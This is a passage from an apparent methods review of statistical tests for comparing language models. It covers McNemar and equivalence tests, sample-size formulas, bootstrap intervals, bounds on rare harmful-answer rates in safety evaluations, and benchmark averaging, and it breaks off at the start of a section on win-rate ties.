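In 1947, the statistician Quinn McNemar pointed out that only the disagreements matter when testing whether two such scores differ. If the models are equally accurate, each disagreement is as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. Let $b$ be the number of questions that only the reference gets right and $c$ the number that only the cheaper method gets right. McNemar's statistic is

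$$\frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c}$$

If the models are equally accurate, this approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. In the example, it is 100/170 = 0.59, which gives p = 0.44, the same p-value as the ordinary test in the first section. The two tests are almost identical, but McNemar's leaves $d^2$ out of the standard error because the null hypothesis sets the difference to zero.

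*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to check whether a change that makes a model cheaper to run has also made it less accurate. The p-value in this version is the exact probability of at least $b$ heads in $b + c$ tosses of a fair coin. The test is one-sided, which roughly halves the p-value when accuracy has fallen. In the invented example, the probability of at least 90 heads in 170 tosses is about 0.25.

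The researchers applied the test to Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, an open language model, on six benchmarks with 25,282 questions. One compressed version used 8-bit numbers for the model's attention calculations and for the stored results it reuses as it generates text. Accuracy fell by 0.79 points, from 42.43% to 41.65%. The original correctly answered 1,241 questions that the compressed version got wrong, and the compressed version correctly answered 1,042 that the original got wrong. If the two were equally accurate, a split this uneven would be very unlikely (p = 1.69 × 10⁻⁵).

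The paired standard error was 0.19 points. Treating the scores as independent would have raised it to 0.44 points and widened the 95% interval to include zero.

### Detecting a loss and ruling out a large one

The drop of 0.79 points is clearly real, but it may be too small to matter. If the true loss is between zero and the margin, the null hypotheses of McNemar's test and the non-inferiority test are both false, and a large enough experiment will reject both.

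Kübler and colleagues did not set a margin, but their published counts are enough to test one. The table shows the results of applying a 2-point margin to three compressed versions of the same model and to the invented example.

| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval | Loss detected | Loss of 2 points ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | -1.0 | -3.55 to +1.55 | no | no |
| 8-bit weights and activations | +0.04 | -0.32 to +0.41 | no | yes |
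| 8-bit attention and stored results | -0.79 | -1.16 to -0.42 | yes | yes |
| 4-bit weights | -1.73 | -2.17 to -1.29 | yes | no |

All four combinations are possible, so neither test can replace the other. An informal rule that accepts any observed drop of up to 2 points would pass the 4-bit version in the last row, even though that version's true loss may be more than 2 points.

These results pool six benchmarks, and the losses differed across them. The version with 8-bit attention lost 2.0 points on 5,000 hard mathematics problems, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 3.1. With a 2-point margin, it is non-inferior on the pooled questions but not on mathematics alone.

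In the four *NOLLI* cases from the first section, both answers are also yes. The paired tests used 900 puzzles whose English and Korean versions came from the same random seeds:

| Model | English minus Korean | McNemar p | Equivalence p (10-point margin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +4.8 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +3.3 | 0.04 | 0.00003 |
| Gemini 3.1 | +2.4 | 0.04 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
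| EXAONE-4.0 | -3.2 | 0.04 | 0.00001 |

The evidence of a difference is weak for the last three models. The researchers tested 12 models without correcting the McNemar p-values for multiple testing, so one or two values just below 0.05 would not be surprising even if language made no difference. The evidence of equivalence is strong, but only because the margin is wide. The margin matches the tolerance the researchers allowed when they set the difficulty of the puzzles. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the reported p-values imply a standard error of about 1.85 points and a 90% interval from about 1.8 to 7.8 points, so this model would have failed the equivalence test with a 5-point margin.

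Adding questions that both models answer correctly would also affect the two tests differently. In the invented example, McNemar's p-value would stay at 0.44, because it depends only on the questions that exactly one model answers correctly. The difference in accuracy would shrink, and with enough added questions the cheaper method would pass the non-inferiority test, as it did on the mostly easy questions in the third section.

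### How often models disagree

Singh used public records of models' answers to individual questions to measure discordance in 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on a single task. The models range from 1.3 to 405 billion parameters. The median discordance rate was 12.0%, about five times the median difference in accuracy of 2.2 points. Most of the changes cancelled out, because the compressed model got some questions wrong that the original had answered correctly, and answered others correctly that the original had got wrong.

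In 145 comparisons, the two models had exactly the same score, but in 128 of these they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a compressed model missed 34 of 198 geography questions that the other model got right, and got 34 right that the other model missed.

The factor of five results partly from small tests. Most of the comparisons come from MMLU, and Singh counts each of its 57 subjects separately, with an average of about 250 questions. Two equally accurate models that disagree on 12% of 250 questions will differ in score by about 1.5 points or more half the time, by chance. With 10,000 questions, the median difference would be 0.23 points, and discordance would be about 50 times that difference. Exact ties are also common in small tests, with two equally accurate models that disagree on 30 questions tying about 14% of the time. The survey therefore shows that answers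 often change when scores do not, but a laboratory cannot assume that the same ratio applies to its own models.

With a 2-point margin, 121 of the 1,707 comparisons passed an equivalence test and 390 showed a significant difference on McNemar's test. In 1,207 (71%), neither test gave a positive result. The three counts add up to 11 more than the total, so 11 comparisons were both equivalent within the margin and significantly different.

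### How many questions a test needs

The number of questions depends on the discordance rate and the margin. If the models are truly equal, the standard error is $\sqrt{p_d/n}$, so $p_d$ replaces $2(\sigma^2 + v)$ in the formula that Knopov and Shvai use for training runs. For 80% power at the 5% level, a non-inferiority test needs

$$n = \frac{p_d\,(1.645 + 0.84)^2}{m^2} = \frac{6.18\,p_d}{m^2}$$

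questions, and an equivalence test needs

$$n = \frac{p_d\,(1.645 + 1.28)^2}{m^2} = \frac{8.56\,p_d}{m^2}$$

Singh uses the first formula for equivalence. With that many questions, the observed difference is too low 20% of the time and too high another 20%, so the power is only 60%. Singh's counts are therefore correct for non-inferiority, but equivalence needs about 39% more questions. The table gives both counts for a 2-point margin, assuming the models are truly equal and have the median discordance rate from the survey.

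| Benchmark | Discordance | Questions for non-inferiority | Questions for equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 3.4% | 519 | 719 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | 4.4% | 681 | 943 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 4.8% | 749 | 1,037 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 5.2% | 800 | 1,108 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 9.2% | 1,416 | 1,961 |
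| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 14.0% | 2,164 | 2,998 |
| All comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 | 2,570 |

GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, which is enough for equivalence by the original count but not by the corrected one. IFEval has 541 prompts, too few for either test, although its discordance rate comes from just eight comparisons. Showing equivalence within 1 point on MMLU would take about 12,000 questions, four times as many as showing it within 2 points.

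With the correction, detecting a difference takes fewer questions than certifying equivalence at the same margin, whereas the paper says it takes more. An ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level has a threshold of 1.96, so detecting a true difference of 2 points with 80% power takes about (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.85 times $p_d/m^2$ questions. The multiplier for equivalence is 6.18 before the correction and 8.56 after it. On MMLU, detecting the difference takes about 2,750 questions and certifying equivalence takes 2,998.

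*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) takes such limits into account. It tested language models on questions from the American law school admission test, using McNemar's exact test to look for differences and TOST with a 2-point margin to look for equivalence. The researchers ran TOST on a set of 1,037 questions but not on an official test of 77, which they considered too small. The official test was indeed too small, because a single changed answer moves the score by 1.3 points and would prevent a finding of equivalence. By the corrected formula, even 1,037 questions give 80% power only if discordance is below about 4.8%. Two sets of answers that are each 99% correct meet this condition, since they can disagree on at most 2% of questions, but sets that are each 92% correct may not, since they could disagree on up to 16%.

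### Why difficulty does not set the number

Neither formula contains the models' accuracy. A question adds to the variance only if one model gets it right and the other gets it wrong, so a question that both get wrong adds no more than one that both get right. GPQA is harder than MMLU: the original models in Singh's survey had a median accuracy of 37% on GPQA and 49% on MMLU. But a test on GPQA needs only about a third as many questions, because compression changed fewer of the results.

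High accuracy does limit discordance, because two models that score near the top of the scale can differ on only a small share of items, as in the law school example. A low required number of items may therefore reflect the ceiling problem from the third section, and is not a reason to choose a benchmark.

Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by dropping questions on which the models are unlikely to disagree. They had the original model answer the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, ten times with some randomness. On 5,604 questions, the result was the same every time. The remaining questions contained 86% of the disagreements caused by 4-bit compression and 89% of those caused by 8-bit attention.

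This works well for detecting a loss, but a parity test needs two precautions. Dropping agreements makes the difference look larger, so the laboratory must divide by the original number of questions or enlarge the margin in proportion. It must also account for the 11% to 14% of disagreements that the shorter test misses. If most of those were losses, the test would understate how much worse the cheaper method is.

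### Planning the invented example

With a discordance rate of 17% and a 2-point margin, the laboratory needs about 2,630 questions for non-inferiority and 3,640 for equivalence. It used only 1,000, so even if the models were equal, the non-inferiority test had a 46% chance of passing and the equivalence test had no chance. The regulators' stricter error rate of 2.5% would raise the number of questions needed for non-inferiority to about 3,340.

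These counts assume that the true difference is zero. If the cheaper model is truly worse by $\delta$, the distance $m - \delta$ replaces $m$, as it did for training runs:

$$n = \frac{6.18\,(p_d - \delta^2)}{(m - \delta)^2}$$

If the cheaper method is truly better than the reference, $\delta$ is negative and non-inferiority is easier to show, but equivalence is as hard to show as it would be with a loss of the same size.

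| True difference | Questions for non-inferiority | Questions for equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| +1.0 point | 1,170 | 10,500 |
| +0.5 | 1,680 | 4,750 |
| 0 | 2,630 | 3,640 |
| -0.5 | 4,670 | 4,750 |
| -1.0 | 10,500 | 10,500 |
| -1.5 | 42,000 | 42,000 |

A laboratory takes a risk if it plans a test assuming that the two methods are equally accurate, because a cheaper method is often slightly less accurate. If the true loss is 1 point, the cheaper method will pass a test with 2,630 questions only about 34% of the time. Planning for a loss of half a point is safer and still feasible on a large benchmark.

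The laboratory also has to predict the discordance rate. Singh's figures are probably too low for comparing training methods, because a compressed model is a close copy of its original. Two models compressed in different ways disagreed on 18% to 29% of GSM8K problems, compared with a median of 7.7% in the survey. Kübler and colleagues included one model that had gone through further training, a version of Llama-3.1 8B with part of its network removed. It disagreed with the original on 21% of questions. At that rate, showing equivalence within 2 points would take about 4,500 questions.

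A laboratory can get a better estimate by comparing two runs of the reference method with different seeds before it trains the cheaper model. During the evaluation, it can check the estimate with a script that counts the disagreements without showing which model did better. If there are more disagreements than expected, the laboratory can add questions without having seen the result.

### Whether equal accuracy is enough

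In the invented example, the two models' scores differ by 1 point, but replacing one model with the other would change the result on 17% of questions. The answers themselves can differ on even more questions. In Singh's comparison of two compression methods on GSM8K, the models' accuracy differed by 0.58 points, and 17.7% of problems changed between right and wrong. On another 11.0%, both models were wrong but gave different answers.

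Kübler and colleagues argue against using a threshold on the discordance rate to detect a loss of accuracy. Some researchers treat a high rate as damage in itself, and Dutta and colleagues had proposed regarding a rate of 5% or more as significant. Even rerunning the unchanged Llama model with the same command altered 1.3% of the results, because small rounding differences can lead the model to generate different text. Moving it to different hardware or software altered 2.4% to 2.8%. The version with 8-bit weights and activations disagreed with the original on 8.7% of questions without any detectable loss, while the version with 8-bit attention disagreed on 9.0% and was clearly worse, so the discordance rate could not have distinguished the two.

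This argument is convincing for a claim about accuracy. Disagreements that cancel out leave the expected number of right answers unchanged, and they already count against the cheaper method by widening the interval. But equal accuracy does not establish the stronger claim that two models are interchangeable. A company that has checked a model's answers to its customers' most common questions would have to check them again after switching models.

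Retraining the reference with a new seed changes many answers, so some disagreement is normal even without a change of method. If two reference runs disagree on 16% of questions, a 17% disagreement between the reference and the cheaper method is no cause for concern. If the two reference runs disagree on only 6%, the same 17% means the cheaper method has changed the model's behaviour in a way that the overall score does not show.

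A small overall difference can include a large loss on one subject. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 questions are medical. Of these, the cheaper model gets 30 wrong that the reference got right, and 8 right that the reference got wrong. On the other 800, those counts are 60 and 72. The overall difference is still -1.0 point, but the cheaper model is 11 points worse on the medical questions (95% interval from 5 to 17), and its gain of 1.5 points on the others doesn't help people who need medical answers.

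Once the laboratory has saved the individual answers, it can easily count losses and gains by subject. With many subjects, however, some will show a large loss by chance, so the laboratory should choose the important ones beforehand and give each its own margin. Each chosen subject also needs enough questions for its own non-inferiority test. At the same discordance rate and a 2-point margin, that would take about 2,630 medical questions, and the example has only 200.

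## Bootstrap intervals and results from several benchmarks

The paired standard error suits a comparison of two models on one accuracy score with independent questions. But often the questions come in groups, the laboratory has several runs of each method, or the score isn't a simple average. The bootstrap handles these cases by treating the test questions as a stand-in for all questions of the same kind, drawing thousands of simulated tests from them, and measuring how much the result varies.

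### The paired bootstrap

For two models that answered the same $n$ questions, the procedure has four steps:

1. Draw $n$ questions at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. For each drawn question, take both models' results.
3. Compute the difference between the two scores on the drawn questions.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the differences.

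The second step preserves the pairing. Drawing separate questions for each model would give an interval as wide as the one for independent samples.

The analyst then reads off the percentiles that match the planned test, with $m$ for the margin.

| Test | Percentiles | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Non-inferiority at 5% | 5th | above $-m$ |
| Non-inferiority at 2.5% (regulators) | 2.5th | above $-m$ |
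| Equivalence (TOST) at 5% | 5th and 95th | both between $-m$ and $+m$ |

TOST at the 5% level uses the 90% bootstrap interval, which runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, because each of its two tests allows a 5% error in its own tail. Bootstrap software usually reports a 95% interval, from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile. Using that interval for TOST doesn't increase the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence, but it takes about 23% more questions to reach 80% power when the two models are equal. *Is Serving-Time Language-Model Inference Necessary for Recommendation?* (2026) uses the 5th percentile of 10,000 paired resamples as the bound for non-inferiority, and the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles for ordinary two-sided comparisons.

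The 90% interval works for TOST only if it leaves 5% on each side. An analyst who chose the shortest 90% interval might leave 8% on one side and 2% on the other, and then accept a bad method up to 8% of the time. *REACT to NHST* (2023) notes more generally that an arbitrary 90% interval does not guarantee a 5% error rate for equivalence, but any valid 95% interval does.

In the invented example, the 5th and 95th bootstrap percentiles are about -3.1 and +1.1, the same as the 90% interval from the formula. Because of this kind of agreement, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), the source of much current practice, considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the score is complicated.

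The margin may depend on the data, as it does when the cheaper method must keep at least half of the reference's gain over the untreated baseline. The laboratory can test this directly by computing the cheaper method's score minus the average of the reference and baseline scores in every resample, and checking that the 5th percentile is above zero. The recommendation study set its margin as a share of the reference's score but had not saved the data needed to resample the two together, so it describes those results as sensitivity checks, not as non-inferiority tests.

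*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* uses the bootstrap to set its margin, which is less convincing. The margin is half of the reference's gain or twice the bootstrap standard error of the pretrained model's score, whichever is larger. The second term is meant to prevent an implausibly tight margin when the gain is small. But a test with fewer prompts has a larger standard error, so this rule gives a worse experiment a wider margin. If the standard error were 1.5 points and the gain 2 points, the margin would be 3 points, and a method that produced no gain could pass.

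### Related questions

Questions that share a passage, a template or a code repository are not independent, so the bootstrap should resample these groups, called clusters, and keep every question in each one.

Miller measured how much grouping related questions affects the standard errors of Anthropic's models' scores on three benchmarks. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Its standard error was 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he allowed for the passages, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. For MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems translated into several languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. It barely changed for RACE-H, another reading test, which has only three or four questions per passage. These figures are for single scores. In a paired comparison, some of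 the shared difficulty cancels, but the laboratory still has to check whether grouping affects the standard error, because one model may be worse than the other on particular passages.

The correction is sometimes small. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared models' research proposals in 1,200 pairs, six from each of 200 groups of related literature. Resampling whole groups widened the intervals by 11% to 27% and did not change the ranking. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise resamples whole questions, because paraphrases of the same question are not independent evidence.

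Cluster resampling needs a reasonable number of clusters. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured coverage, which is how often an interval contains the true value when the experiment is repeated many times. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage. Every test in the table had 100 mathematics problems, but the number of templates used to generate them varied between tests.

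| Templates | Problems from each | Coverage, problems treated as independent | Coverage, templates drawn whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 | 2 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 | 5 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 | 10 | 51% | 85% |

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories, the results were worse. With 40 tasks from two repositories, resampling whole repositories gave 53% coverage. With one repository, coverage was 0% because every resample contained the same tasks, so the interval had no width.

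Ten clusters are too few to estimate how clusters differ, so Qiu estimates the correlation between results within a cluster, $\rho$, from a pilot or from earlier models' published results. With $V$ questions per cluster, multiplying the ordinary standard error by $\sqrt{1 + (V-1)\rho}$ brought coverage back to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated tests. With ten problems from each template and a $\rho$ of 0.74, the multiplier was 2.77. A laboratory comparing two models would need the within-cluster correlation of the *differences* between their results, which is usually smaller.

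### Resampling training runs

For a claim about two training methods, the analyst has to resample the runs as well as the test items. In each resample, Knopov and Shvai draw runs with replacement within each method, draw one set of test items, and score all the selected runs on those items.

They tested this scheme in a simulation with two equally good methods. When AUROC varied a lot between runs (a standard deviation of 0.01), 95% intervals that resampled only the items contained the true difference about 53% of the time. Adding runs did not help, because it made these intervals narrower without accounting for the variation between runs. Intervals that resampled both runs and items contained the true difference about 84% of the time with two runs per method, and 94% to 95% of the time with five to eight.

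The shortfall with two runs occurs because resampling two values understates the variance of their average by half. If the variation between items is negligible, the interval runs from the smallest to the largest difference between a run of one method and a run of the other. It misses the true difference whenever both runs of one method beat both runs of the other after adjusting for that difference, which happens a third of the time. Half of those misses favour the cheaper method, so a non-inferiority test based on this interval would accept a method that is worse by the full margin about 17% of the time, when the limit should be 5%. Switching from the 90% to the 95% interval would not help, because with two runs per method both intervals have the same endpoints.

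The scheme can also produce intervals that are too wide. When runs differed very little, the intervals covered the true value 98% to 100% of the time, because drawing runs and items separately counts some of the noise more than once. Knopov and Shvai therefore use the bootstrap to report uncertainty and base the verdict on the t-test on the scores of individual runs. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* similarly compares trained methods with t-intervals over five seeds, and resamples seeds and prompts together only for comparisons with the pretrained model.

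Resampling only the items is still correct for a narrower claim about two particular models. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) averages each method's results over seeds within every resample but does not resample the seeds, so its intervals apply only to the models it trained. The recommendation study acknowledges the same limitation.

### When neither model fails

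The bootstrap only resamples observed results, so it fails when an outcome never occurs in the data. Suppose a laboratory sends 300 dangerous requests to two models and neither gives a harmful answer. Every resample then contains no harmful answers, so every difference is zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0. The cheaper method passes with any margin, however small. The paired standard error is also zero, so an interval based on it gives the same false certainty.

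An exact calculation gives a sensible answer. If a model's true rate of harmful answers is $p$, the probability of seeing none in 300 independent requests is $(1-p)^{300}$. This falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} = 0.0099$$

so the one-sided 95% upper bound for each model is about 1%. A handy approximation, the rule of three, divides 3 by the number of trials. It comes from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who, as *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts, stressed that observing no events does not show that the risk is zero.

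Switching methods cannot raise the rate of harmful answers by more than the cheaper method's own rate, so the laboratory has ruled out a rise of more than about 1 percentage point. But it has learned nothing about the ratio of the two rates. If the reference gave one harmful answer in 100,000 and the cheaper method gave one in 200, the cheaper method's rate would be 500 times as high. The test would still most likely find no harmful answers from the reference and one or two from the cheaper method, and about 22% of the time it would find none from either.

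*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this calculation to public safety benchmarks. Ruling out a harm rate of 1% takes 299 requests without a failure, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. A model that gives harmful answers to 0.1% of requests has a 73% chance of passing all 313 requests in StrongREJECT without a failure. The largest benchmark in the review has 2,100 requests, and a result with no failures leaves an upper bound of 0.14%, or up to 1,400 harmful answers per million dangerous requests. These figures assume independent requests, and 300 variants of ten basic attacks provide much less evidence than 300 independent requests.

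The bootstrap's upper bound is also too low when a model fails only a few times. With one harmful answer in 300, the bootstrap gives a 95% upper bound of 1.0%, while the exact bound is about 1.6%. For rare failures, a laboratory should report exact bounds and choose the number of requests based on the failure rate it needs to exclude. If it can't run that many, it will learn more about the difference between the methods by using harder requests on which the reference sometimes fails, although the resulting rates won't describe ordinary use.

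### Small benchmarks

Small benchmarks have a milder version of the same problem. A model that answers all 20 questions correctly has a standard error of zero, although its true accuracy could easily be 90%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and measured the coverage of several kinds of interval. Bootstrap intervals and intervals based on the standard error both had too little coverage. For a single model on 100 questions, the usual 95% interval had 92.5% coverage, and coverage was lower on smaller tests.

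For one model, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, or a Bayesian interval. The Bayesian one begins with every accuracy from 0 to 100% equally likely. After $S$ correct answers to $N$ questions, the probability distribution for the true accuracy is

$$\text{Beta}(1 + S,\ 1 + N - S)$$

and the interval runs between its 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. For 20 correct answers out of 20, both methods put the lower limit at about 84%. For two models on the same questions, the recommendation is a Bayesian model of both accuracies and the correlation between the models' results. For grouped questions, it is a Bayesian model that lets accuracy differ between groups.

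The simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian intervals, since they drew the true accuracies from the same distributions those intervals assume. When Bowyer and colleagues changed the distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally covered at least as well as the usual ones. Bowyer and colleagues also disagree with Miller less than their paper's title suggests, because both accept the ordinary standard error for benchmarks with thousands of questions.

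A bootstrap interval can wrongly support a parity claim when two models happen to agree on every question in a small test. If they disagree on 5% of questions in general, a 30-question test has a 21% chance of containing no disagreement. Every resample then shows a difference of zero, so the interval has zero width and fits within any equivalence margin. A better interval method prevents this mistake but doesn't make the estimate more precise. In the invented example, where the models disagree on 17% of questions, a 100-question test gives a standard error of about 4 points, which is too large for any method to show equivalence within 2 points.

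### Averages that hide a loss

Laboratories usually test a model on several benchmarks, and averaging the scores can hide a large loss on one of them. Kübler and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3.1 8B that had part of its network removed and was then trained further. The table compares this version with the original.

| Benchmark | Questions | Original | Pruned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
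| BBH | 5,761 | 46.42 | 46.50 | +0.08 |
| GPQA | 1,192 | 29.61 | 28.52 | -1.09 |
| IFEval | 541 | 7.95 | 13.31 | +5.36 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 19.02 | 12.70 | -6.32 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 32.92 | 29.41 | -3.51 |
| MuSR | 756 | 38.49 | 46.56 | +8.07 |
| Plain average of the six | | 29.07 | 29.50 | +0.43 |
| All questions pooled | 25,282 | 32.72 | 30.13 | -2.59 |

The plain average rose by 0.43 points even though the model's score on hard mathematics fell by a third. The gains came from the two smallest benchmarks, which contain 5% of the questions. Pooling the questions reverses the conclusion, but the weights this gives the benchmarks are also arbitrary. MMLU-Pro accounts for nearly half of the pooled result only because it has 12,032 questions.

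The choice of benchmarks can affect an average as much as their weights do. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026) resampled whole benchmarks to test how much its average depended on which ones were included. One model had the highest average in 52% of resamples. Without BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, that figure fell to 27% and another model came first in 67%. Resampling benchmarks can reveal this sensitivity, but a handful of benchmarks is too few to support a precise interval, just as a handful of clusters is. It is usually better to treat the benchmarks as fixed, resample the questions within each one, and limit the claim to those benchmarks.

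### Which claims need a correction for multiple tests

If a laboratory claims parity only when the cheaper method passes on every benchmark, it needs no correction for multiple tests, for the same reason that TOST needs none. The claim is false only if the method passes on a benchmark where it is worse by at least the margin, which happens at most 5% of the time. *CIVeX* (2026), a system that checks a software agent's actions before they run, also uses this rule, allowing an action only if every causal model under consideration gives a safe result.

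Requiring a method to pass on every benchmark lowers the power. If each of five independent tests has 80% power, an equally good method passes all five only 33% of the time ($0.8^5$). Raising that to 80% requires a power of about 96% on each test, which takes 82% more questions, or about 4,800 per benchmark instead of 2,630 in the invented example. The power is somewhat higher when the same training runs supply the scores on all the benchmarks, because a good run tends to raise several of the scores together.

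Claiming parity on whichever benchmarks the method passes requires a correction for multiple tests. If the cheaper method is worse by the full margin on all five benchmarks, it still has a 23% chance of passing at least one. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the error rate by the number of tests, so each of the five uses a 1% error rate instead of 5%. Keeping the same power then takes about 62% more questions. The laboratory can avoid the correction by naming one main benchmark in advance and reporting the others as supporting evidence.

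A test that reports damage when any benchmark shows a loss does need a correction, because each extra benchmark is another chance of a false alarm. Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to combine benchmarks: pooling all the questions, combining the p-values with Fisher's method, and taking the benchmark with the clearest loss and simulating how clear the worst loss would be by chance. Reporting damage when any of the three gives p below 0.05 could produce false alarms up to 15% of the time, although the rate was lower in their simulations.

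The pooled test and the worst-benchmark test disagreed for a version of Llama-3.1 8B Instruct with 8-bit weights. The pooled loss was 0.11 points (p = 0.21), but the worst-benchmark test gave p = 0.014. On GPQA, the compressed model missed 17 questions that the original had answered correctly and correctly answered 4 that the original had missed. The net loss was 1.1 points, with a 90% interval from about 0.5 to 1.7, so the model would still be non-inferior on GPQA with a 2-point margin.

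A laboratory can also require the average to be within 2 points of the reference and no single benchmark to be more than 4 points worse, if it can justify both figures. Since the method must pass every test, no correction for multiple testing is necessary. A 4-point margin takes a quarter as many questions as a 2-point one.

### Pooling several models

Researchers can pool models as well as benchmarks. *Steering Under Compression* (Bhandari and Wade, 2026) studied activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activations. Steering usually makes a model a little worse at other tasks. The paper tested whether steering reduces accuracy on school mathematics problems more in compressed models than in uncompressed ones, and preregistered a margin of 3 points with 90% intervals. The table shows the compressed model's extra loss of accuracy, in percentage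 points, when models are steered towards a positive or negative tone. A positive number means the compressed model lost more accuracy.

| Model | 8-bit (INT8) | 4-bit (NF4) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | -1.1 (-3.9 to +1.6) | +1.4 (-1.6 to +4.3) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.2 (-3.9 to +6.3) | +1.2 (-5.5 to +7.9) |
| Mistral-7B | -2.4 (-7.0 to +2.2) | -8.0 (-13.5 to -2.4) |
| Pooled | -1.0 (-2.6 to +0.7) | -1.7 (-6.7 to +3.3) |

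The results for each model alone were inconclusive, while the pooled 8-bit result counted as equivalent. Bhandari and Wade had expected this pattern. Their power analysis had shown that a single model had almost no chance of passing, so they planned to pool 12 combinations of model and behaviour. They report only three of those combinations and call the pooled verdict descriptive.

That caution is justified. The published figures imply that the pooled interval uses the normal threshold of 1.645, which is reasonable for the average of these three models. A claim about models in general should treat them as a sample of three, for which the t threshold is 2.92. The 8-bit interval would then run from about -3.9 to +2.0, and the equivalence test would be inconclusive. The result would still show non-inferiority, which is enough for someone who wants to use the compressed model and only cares whether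 it is worse. By that standard, Qwen and Mistral pass individually at 8 bits, but Llama does not.

A pooled result is also weak evidence about any one model. For Llama, the extra accuracy loss from steering could be as high as 6.3 points. Steering seemed to reduce accuracy less in the 4-bit Mistral model than in the original, but the 4-bit model had already lost 18 points on the mathematics problems before any steering, so it had less accuracy left to lose. A company choosing a compressed model would need to test its accuracy before steering separately from the loss that steering causes.

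### The region of practical equivalence

Some researchers prefer a Bayesian analysis, which gives a probability that the methods are equivalent. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the true difference before the experiment, and updates it with the data to give a posterior. *Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016) recommends defining a region of practical equivalence, which serves as the margin, and calculating the posterior probability that the difference lies below, inside or above it. For classifiers, the paper uses a region of 1 point either way and declares two classifiers equivalent if the probability inside it exceeds 95%.

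The 95% threshold can come from comparing the harm of a wrong verdict with the harm of reaching no verdict. If a wrong verdict is 20 times as bad, a verdict is worthwhile only when its probability of being wrong is below 5%. A laboratory that considers a false claim of parity more serious than that can raise the threshold.

Benavoli and colleagues applied the rule to 540 comparisons between classifiers. An ordinary test found no significant difference in 341 of them. Of these, 74 had a probability of equivalence above 95%, and the other 267 were undecided. Like TOST, the analysis separates evidence of equivalence from a lack of evidence.

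In the invented example, a flat prior (all differences equally likely) gives a 77% probability that the models are within 2 points of each other, 22% that the cheaper one is worse by more than that, and 1% that it is better by more than that. These probabilities are easier to use in a decision than the word "inconclusive".

The rule does not guarantee a 5% limit on false claims of equivalence. A reader who wants protection from overconfident claims has good reason to care about that limit, although Benavoli and colleagues write that "we need not think in terms of Type-I errors". Suppose the laboratory believes beforehand that the methods are nearly the same, and expresses this as a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 point. The same data now give a 98% probability of equivalence, and the cheaper method passes. With this prior, a method that was truly 2 points worse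 would pass about 46% of the time. If the prior is right, losses that large are rare and the posterior probability is correct, but the prior already assumes much of what the laboratory set out to prove.

Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, showed by simulation that the choice between Bayesian and frequentist tests matters less than the choice of threshold. They tested a related rule, which declares equivalence when the most credible range of differences lies entirely inside the equivalence region. To hold the error rate at 5%, that range had to contain from 34% to 94% of the posterior probability, depending on the sample size, the margin and the prior. After they adjusted the Bayesian rules to this error rate, these and the best frequentist test declared equivalence almost equally often.

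The margin is just as hard to choose in a Bayesian analysis. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) acknowledges that the analyst sets the limits of the region and that no limits are uniquely correct. A laboratory that uses this approach to claim parity should fix the region and the prior before the experiment. It should also report the result with a flat prior, so that readers can see how much of the conclusion comes from the data.

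## Win rates and the treatment of ties

Accuracy scores require questions with checkable answers. For open-ended requests, such as drafting a letter or summarizing a report, researchers usually compare two models' answers to the same prompt. A judge, either a person or another language model, picks the better answer or declares a tie. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, and it depends heavily on how the researchers count ties.

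Ties are common. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were ties. A judge can declare a tie for reasons other than the models being equally good, so a high tie rate alone doesn't show that they are.

### What a tie can mean

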